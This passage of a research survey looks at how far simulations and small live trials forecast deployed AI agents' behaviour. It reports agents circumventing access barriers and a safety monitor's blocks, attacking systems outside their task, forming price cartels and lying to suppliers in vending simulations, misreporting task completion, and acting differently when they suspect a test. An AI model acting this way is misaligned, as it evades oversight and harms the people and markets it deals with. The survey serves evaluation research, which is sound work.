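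$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

The middle ratio compares real and simulated replies in conversations from the same release, so it measures the simulator's error. In the last ratio, the model and the simulator stay the same and only the conversations change, so it measures the error from using old conversations. The forecast can be right by luck if the two errors cancel, as when the simulator halves a rate and the old conversations double it.

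The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, a fault they have since fixed. Tools were another problem, because a web search can return different results from one day to the next and calculator hacking depends on how the browser tool behaves.

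The ratio for the conversations also measures the response gap, mixed with exogenous drift, and it was at most about 2.5 for every behavior. But measuring it required releasing the model, and drift in the opposite direction could have hidden some of the response. Rates also varied from week to week under a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks.

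Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a more extreme test with much older conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases.

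For ordinary chat, then, using conversations that are years old reduces the accuracy of predictions surprisingly little. But for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. About two thirds of their WildChat conversations contain at most two messages from the user, and few resemble a long task with tools. Old conversations are a poor basis for predicting how an agent will behave once its users have started asking for different work.

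### One reply at a time

Deployment Simulation tests a new model on one reply in a conversation that an older model helped to write. Suppose a user spends ten messages planning a database with the old model. In the simulation, the new model writes only the tenth reply. But it might have pointed out at the second message that the plan couldn't work, and then the last eight messages would not have been written.

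Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is consistent with the limited effect of old conversations, but the experiments were preliminary. Later turns may matter little for misbehavior in chat, or they may matter but the simulated continuations weren't accurate enough to help.

The researchers warn against extending their results to a step change in what models can do. If a new model can spend money and the old one couldn't, the recordings contain no user reactions to a purchase. More recordings wouldn't fix this, although they do slowly make rare failures easier to catch. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

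### Simulating the tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one reply. Once a call differs from the recording, the recorded results no longer apply, so simulating even one reply requires an environment that responds to the agent's calls.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to write the tools' responses and gave it four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command can get an identical result, including a temporary failure;
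- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need outside services;
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- access to outside services that allows reading but not changing anything.

The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A language-model judge saw the beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

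However, a simulator can produce a convincing transcript and still get the environment's response wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that looks unused. The simulator reports that the deletion succeeded and that the program's next run did too, but the real program needed the folder and would have crashed. Both outcomes look plausible, so the judge can't tell which is correct. Market simulators had the same weakness, since the one with the most lifelike output wasn't the one that reacted most realistically to orders.

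The average can also hide the cases that matter. Severe misbehavior is very rare, occurring in about one task in 740 in one of OpenAI's later simulations. A simulator that answered ordinary commands perfectly but invented results for the few unusual ones, such as deletions or changes of access rights, would fool the judge almost every time. Yet those invented results could determine whether the agent misbehaves. For example, if the simulator refuses a request, the agent may look for a way around the refusal, which it would have no reason to do if the request were granted.

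Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, so it helps least with unusual actions. When the simulator can run a command in the copied code, the result doesn't depend on guesswork. For outside services, trying a sample of unusual actions on disposable test accounts and comparing the real results with the simulated ones would be a better check than the judge.

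Comparing behavior is also more informative than comparing transcripts. When the researchers reran GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. This is a fairly easy test, since a model that repeats its earlier commands can receive their recorded results. Predicting the next model's behavior is harder. According to OpenAI's system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation, and monitoring of employees' real use found increases of similar size. However, some of the simulated tasks came from employees' work with an earlier version of Sol, so this was only partly a forecast from the old model's data.

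The same document reports that OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, because it had changed the simulator so much since making them.

### When the response changes the agent

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Pan, Jones and colleagues, was an early demonstration that models pursuing a goal during use can cause harm as a side effect, without any retraining. An agent that keeps revising its posts to get more attention may make them more toxic. An agent that can't pay a bill because an account is empty may take the money from another account without asking. Pan and colleagues argued that tests on fixed datasets miss such behavior because it appears only after the environment responds to the agent's actions.

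Some newer tests start when the feedback arrives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated office tasks in which the agent has just run into an access error or a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In a similar test, a second model had just blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something very similar again, and Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training ended, so Astra can't have trained on them.

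These tests measure how an agent reacts to a barrier, but not how often it will meet one. If Sol ran into such a warning in one task in a hundred, the 64% rate would mean trouble in 0.64% of tasks. A more persistent or capable agent will attempt more and meet more barriers, which a test that always starts at the barrier doesn't measure.

### A simulated shop and a real one

An agent that runs a business has to deal with the results of its own prices, orders and promises. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has built both simulated and real versions of this task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulated version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it. A model's score is its average over five runs.

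In the newest results, several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, \$11,182. Claude Fable 5 had gone further two months earlier. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how it lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

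None of this would show up if the agent ran its machine against recorded prices, because it can't form a cartel without a rival that can agree to one. But the rivals here are other language models, and human shopkeepers might refuse the offer, report it or take longer to break the deal.

The real shop had different problems. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a loss. A later report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools and stricter procedures. The agent had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

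The customers changed as well. Employees got tired of asking the agent for discounts and tried other tricks. One got it to prepare a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which US law forbids. Another persuaded it that a colleague had been elected the company's chief executive. When these attempts became less frequent, Anthropic handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. A simulation whose customers only asked for discounts would have made the problem look nearly solved.

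Adding a second agent as a manager cut discounts by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the losses continued in other forms. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic attributes this partly to the manager and shopkeeper running on the same model and sharing its blind spots, a known problem when copies of one agent act together.

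These results don't measure the gap between simulation and reality. No published comparison here tests the same model in both under the same conditions, and the models in the newest simulated contests are more than a year newer than those in the first shop. Employees who enjoy fooling an agent are also not typical customers. But people in the shop looked for weaknesses and, when one stopped working, looked for another, a kind of response the simulation was likely to miss. Epoch AI notes that Vending-Bench 2 draws on lessons from real deployments, and its dishonest suppliers make it a harder test, but a simulation can include only tricks that somebody has already thought of.

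### Simulated users

Many tests of agents also use a language model to simulate the user. For conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI replaced fixed dialogues with simulated users that respond to what the model writes. These simulations can reveal faults that develop over a long exchange and can't be found by testing a single reply.

OpenAI deliberately made these simulated users adversarial and warns that the resulting error rates aren't typical of real use. The results include no comparison with people in similar conversations, so an improvement shows only that a model handles these simulated users better. The choice of simulated user can matter a great deal, as it did in the household experiment by Patel and Chernova.

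A useful comparison would give people and simulated users the same tasks with the same agents. It would also have to run long enough for people to learn how they can exploit the agent, which took months in the office shop.

### Agents that notice the test

An unresponsive world can mislead in a second way, by revealing itself. If an agent writes to five colleagues and nobody ever answers, it may conclude that it is in a test and behave more carefully than it would at work. The test then leaves out the colleagues' responses and also changes the behavior it was supposed to measure. Removing every clue isn't a reliable remedy, because an empty environment can itself be a clue, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*

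Williams and colleagues measured this *evaluation awareness* in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify finished conversations as real or as tests. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
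|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first measure shows only that GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when asked. The model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The other two measures come closer to capturing the model's reasoning while it works, but they miss anything it doesn't write down. On all three, the simulated conversations were much closer to real use than to the ordinary tests. The simulation had an advantage, though, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had written.

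The newest agents have been harder to keep from noticing that they are being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several models did the original work, so the 0.76% figure doesn't show how often Astra would think of a test in real use. But the difference between Astra and Sol on the same tasks suggests that a simulator realistic enough for one model may not be for the next.

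In that simulation's main result, Astra took severe actions in 34 tasks and Sol in 73, a reduction of 53%. If Astra behaved well because it suspected a test, it could take severe actions more often in real use. OpenAI therefore left out all tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, and the reduction was then 57%. Openly stated suspicion probably doesn't explain the result, but Astra may have suspected a test without saying so. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge, which mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. However, that judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may notice things that Sol doesn't.

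Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own results. It found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### The price of a real environment

Connecting the agent to the real world would make the test more realistic, but it would also let the agent do harm. Williams and colleagues point out that the agent could leak data or make damaging changes during the test meant to forecast such harm. This happened in July 2026, when a model that AISI was testing with live internet access attacked a real software project.

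Read-only access is a compromise. The agent gets accurate information about the present state of a service, but its own changes never reach that service, so read-only access can't show how the real environment would respond to them. If the agent changes a customer's address and then looks the customer up, the real service still has the old address, and the simulator has to generate the new record and everything that follows from it.

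AISI has since built a fully simulated test. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models wrote all the tools' responses, and Astra could not reach any real system. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

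The large difference shows that clearer instructions help, at least in this simulation. The rates themselves are harder to interpret because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognized a target as simulated, the 60 attacks are weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions, so an agent that attacks only what it believes to be fake can still attack something real.

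## Small live trials and what they miss

Even in a live trial, an agent may operate on too small a scale to affect its environment. A trading agent that buys half a bitcoin, or a shopping agent with fifty customers, may change almost nothing around it. Developers then learn how the agent handles existing conditions, but not how it would respond to changes it had caused.

### Ten thousand dollars in a real market

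In October 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six language models \$10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on the exchange Hyperliquid, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the company used real money because paper trading leaves out some difficulties of executing trades, including counterparties who profit from a trader's mistakes.

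The post includes the log of one trade, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at \$108,026 each, a position of about \$67,000 funded mostly with borrowed money. Trading volume averaged about 5,000 bitcoin every four hours, so the order was about 0.002% of a day's volume. If daily volatility was 2% and $Y$ was 0.5, the square-root law gives a price impact of 0.005%, or about \$3 on the whole position. Claude paid 0.04% more than the price in its prompt, about nine times the estimated impact. The market had probably moved while the model was reasoning, and buyers also pay slightly more than the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell.

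The contest therefore tested the models' decisions, delays and fees, but hardly tested their impact. With an account a thousand times as large, the same trade would have been 2% of a day's volume, and the formula gives an impact of 0.14%. No one could have learned this from the log of the small trade.

Fees were a much larger expense. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Qwen3 Max paid \$1,654 in fees and finished with a profit of \$2,232, while ChatGPT lost \$6,267. Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money a week before the end, so a slightly shorter trial would have made them look far more successful. Nof1 later ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and a blogger who tracks such contests considers most of them too short and noisy for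 firm conclusions.

Even small accounts can provoke a response from other traders who see their trades. Anyone could check the trades on Hyperliquid, so other traders could have studied the models' habits and bet against them, but the final balances don't show whether anyone did.

### Real prices without real orders

Paper trading tests an agent in real time without risking any money. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a "live deployment" in which a team of nine language-model agents managed a portfolio of US stocks for 102 trading days in a brokerage's paper account. The system recorded every decision before the outcome was known, so the models couldn't have memorized it.

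For a modest account in large US stocks, the missing market impact probably made little difference.

### From 32 backtests to four live accounts

Yu and colleagues developed their 32 trading methods on cryptocurrency prices from 2021 to 2024 and tested them on prices from 2025. They then moved 14 methods, chosen from the best of each type, to paper trading on the OKX exchange from June 4 to September 21, 2026. On August 24, they also gave real money to the four methods with the highest alpha in paper trading so far. (Alpha is the return beyond what a method's exposure to Bitcoin would explain.)

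The 2025 backtest was a poor guide to which methods would make money in paper trading. In the backtest, 23 of the 24 machine-learning methods made money, but none of the eight methods that used language models or learned by trial and error did. In paper trading, only two of the eight selected machine-learning methods made money, while all six methods tested from the other group did.

Yu and colleagues also ran a backtest on the same months as the paper trading, which helps separate the effect of new market conditions from the effect of execution. Among the eight machine-learning methods, the rank correlation between returns in paper trading and in this second backtest is 0.98, calculated from their published figures. The correlation between paper trading and the 2025 backtest is −0.02. The second backtest ranked the methods almost exactly as paper trading did, but it used prices that nobody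 could have had in advance.

Across all 14 methods, the correlation is 0.96 with the second backtest and −0.48 with the one on 2025 prices. The reversal among the language models is harder to interpret because Qwen and DeepSeek traded with tenfold leverage in the 2025 backtest and twofold leverage in paper trading. The paper describes each method's settings as fixed, but its appendix shows this difference.

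The live trial lasted four weeks. These are the returns from all three kinds of test over the same weeks, August 24 to September 21:

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Live trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| XGBoost | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |

Holding Bitcoin would have earned 11.6%. On average, the paper return differed from the live return by 2.9 percentage points and the backtest return by 3.2, so simulated orders on the exchange were barely more accurate than a backtest over the same months. Yu and colleagues emphasize that paper trading halved the average error in alpha, but this comparison covers only four methods, and four weeks are too short to measure alpha precisely.

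These trials are also too short to show whether a method is profitable. Qwen's returns had an annual volatility of 32%, or about 9% over four weeks, so its gain of 3.7% could easily have been a loss. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of $S$, it takes about $(2/S)^2$ years for the average return to reach twice its standard error, which is four years for a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Trading costs are easier to measure, because comparing each order's actual price with its intended price removes most of the market's movement. This difference was about six times as large in live trading as in paper trading for the same four methods. Paper trading clearly understated execution costs, but market impact may not be the reason. Prices also move during delays, and orders may fill at worse prices than the quotes suggest.

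Yu and colleagues don't give the size of the live accounts or compare accounts of different sizes. Such a comparison would help distinguish market impact from price changes during a delay, because only impact grows with order size. Four weeks also gave other traders little time to notice the new methods and adapt.

Few studies report even this much about costs. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how 14 studies of language-model trading reported their costs. Seven gave no relevant information, and none met the full standard, which required figures for commission and at least one other cost.

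### Sales taken from the comparison group

Online platforms can run much larger trials than these, with thousands of users in each group, but size creates another problem. An A/B test assumes that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group's results. When it does, researchers call this *interference*.

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 sellers and 10,000 buyers, each of whom buys one item a week. A new agent writes product descriptions, and buyers are 1.5 times as likely to choose an item with the agent's description. In a trial that gives the agent to half the sellers, those sellers sell 12 items a week each and the others sell 8, so the trial shows a gain of 50%. After full release, every seller has the agent and sells 10 items a week, the same as before the trial, because buyers still make only 10,000 purchases.

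| Share of sellers with the agent | Weekly sales per seller with it | Weekly sales per seller without it | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.93 | 9.95 | 50% |
| 10% | 14.29 | 9.52 | 50% |
| 50% | 12.00 | 8.00 | 50% |
| 100% | 10.00 | – | – |

In this example, interference exaggerates the benefit because sellers compete for a fixed number of buyers. The measured gain is the same whatever the size of the trial, so including more sellers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

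Shared training data can have the opposite effect. Suppose a video site's current recommender, A, gets clicks on 10% of its recommendations. A new version, B, uses some of its recommendations to try untested videos. This lowers its click rate by half a percentage point, but the favorites it discovers add 2 points to the click rate of any recommender that trains on its data. If B replaced A, the click rate would rise to 11.5%.

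In an A/B test where both versions train on everyone's clicks, A also benefits from B's discoveries. If B can find the same favorites with half the users, A's rate rises to 12%, while B's is 11.5%. A wins the trial, although the site would do better with B. If the site then dropped B, A would get no more new discoveries from it and would gradually lose its advantage.

### How to limit interference

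In a *cluster* design, the platform assigns whole groups of competing sellers to one version. For example, if there are 20 towns with 50 sellers each, and buyers shop only in their own town, the platform can give the agent to every seller in half the towns. Sellers then average 10 sales in both kinds of town, so the trial correctly shows no gain. If a fifth of buyers shop across all towns, sellers with the agent average 10.4 sales and the others 9.6, so the trial shows a false gain of about 8% instead of 50%.

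This design is more accurate but less precise, because sellers in the same town share its weather, holidays and customers. As with the combined orders of similar agents, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is now the number of sellers per town and $\rho$ is the correlation between their sales. With 50 sellers per town and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the trial of 1,000 sellers is only as precise as one with about 170 independent sellers. Larger clusters would mean fewer buyers crossing between them, but also fewer clusters to compare.

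A *switchback* design changes the version for the whole market at once, for example on randomly chosen days, so no seller competes with a seller who has a different version. Traders can use this design too, though they can't divide a market in half, by turning the agent on and off. But with daily switching, a four-week trial has only 28 observations, no matter how many orders come in each day. If total daily sales vary by 8%, the difference between 14 days with the agent and 14 without it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a real gain of 5% could go unnoticed.

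Effects can also carry over from one day to the next. If the agent sells out the stock on Monday, Tuesday's results suffer even with the agent turned off. Longer periods between switches reduce this problem but provide fewer comparisons. Sellers who take months to change their prices will hardly respond to a version that runs only every other day.

To avoid the problem of shared training data, the platform can train each version only on its own group's clicks. In the video example, A would then get a click rate of 10% and B 11.5%. But each version then has less data to learn from. If B serves only 5% of users, it trains on a twentieth of the data it would have after release and will probably look worse than it is. Limiting A's training data to 5% of users as well makes the comparison fairer, but then neither score forecasts the click rate after release.

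Sharing data can be useful for evaluating versions, as opposed to training them. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated 10,000 comparisons of two algorithms. Comparing two separate groups' average results selected the worse algorithm 27.5% of the time, while estimating both from the same old records did so 9.1% of the time. With shared records, a chance event that raises one estimate usually raises the other too, so part of the error cancels.

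They also developed a method that brings this advantage to A/B tests. It matched the error rate of existing methods with half the data, but it treats the two groups as independent, so it reduces noise without correcting for interference.

A platform can estimate the bias in its usual trials by running an ordinary A/B test in one part of the market and a cluster test in another. In the marketplace example, the ordinary test would show a gain of 50% and the cluster test almost none. The difference between the two results is an estimate of the bias, and it is too low if the clusters reduce interference without removing it.

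### Releasing an agent in stages

A staged release lets developers measure how the environment responds as more people use the agent. If the marketplace gave its agent to 1% of sellers, then 10%, then 50%, weekly sales per seller with the agent would fall from 14.93 to 14.29 to 12.00. These sellers would still sell 50% more than the others at each stage, but the fall would show that they were increasingly competing with one another.

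The forecast for full release depends on the shape of this curve. A straight line through the results at 1% and 10% gives 7.9 sales per seller at full release, which would be a loss. A line through those at 10% and 50% gives 9.1. The true figure is 10, and both forecasts are too low because the curve flattens as more sellers join.

Noise makes it hard for a trader to measure how impact grows with order size. Doubling an order raises its average impact by 41% under the square-root law and by 100% if impact is linear. If it takes 900 orders of each size to measure average impact to within 10%, as in the earlier calculation, a trader placing one order each trading day would need about seven years to measure both sizes. Other traders' past orders are a more practical source for estimating this relationship.

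Developers can also write down a forecast for each stage before it begins, as OpenAI did for whole releases. If the forecast for the 10% stage is wrong, they have a reason to stop before reaching 50% of users.

A forecast can be accurate for several stages and fail at the next one if the response has a threshold. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false headline rarely caused a crash with 100 DeepSeek agents but usually did with 200. A developer who had tested 25, 50 and 100 agents would have had little reason to expect crashes at 200.

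A stage can also end before people have finished responding. If sellers make 10% of their remaining adjustment each week, a four-week stage shows only 34% of the eventual response. The next stage begins while sellers are still reacting to the last one, so its measurements mix the effects of both. Waiting until results stop changing would help, but developers facing competition may be unwilling to wait for months.

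Opponents may have a reason to behave well during the trial. Suppose a seller discovers a phrase that makes a shopping agent overpay by \$1 per purchase, and the developers would need ten days to notice and fix this. If the agent makes 1,000 purchases a day from the seller during the trial and 100,000 after full release, using the phrase immediately earns \$10,000, while waiting until release earns \$1 million. The seller would therefore wait, and the trial would not reveal the weakness.

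Waiting is less attractive if many sellers know the phrase, since any of them might use it first and alert the developers. A reward for reporting weaknesses could also help, but it has to be large enough to rival what a seller expects to earn after release. Some opponents may still wait, so developers need to be able to withdraw the agent quickly at every stage, including the last.

### What EU law requires of trading algorithms

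European law requires both a sandbox and a restricted first release for trading algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms to test an algorithm in an environment separate from their trading environment. The tests must check, among other things, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets.

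Before deployment, a firm must also set limits on:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades;
- the price, value and number of its orders;
- the positions it can hold;
- the number of trading venues to which it sends orders.

The European Commission says in the introduction to the regulation that these limits should be "cautious" and that firms should monitor the algorithm more closely at first. Both apply even if the algorithm has already succeeded on another venue, which makes sense because traders on the new venue may respond differently. Firms should also be able to withdraw all of an algorithm's orders when necessary.

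The articles on testing and first deployment give no figures for the limits and no schedule for raising them. They also don't require the test market to react to orders, although testing on recorded prices can hardly show a firm whether its algorithm would disrupt a market.

These testing rules still applied in February 2026, when the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published a non-binding briefing on them (ESMA, 2026). The briefing covers two ways an algorithm can go beyond what its original test covered. If a firm splits a large order into small ones, limits on each small order don't control the total, so ESMA expects firms to limit the whole order as well. Small recalibrations can also add up to a major change that nobody has tested. ESMA recommends that firms consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component or using an algorithm in a new market.

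The rules leave out software that only alerts a human trader to an opportunity, as long as no algorithm determines how the order is executed. So they don't cover people who all trade by hand on the same model's advice. The limits on first deployment also apply to each firm separately, so they don't cap the combined orders of many firms that use the same model.
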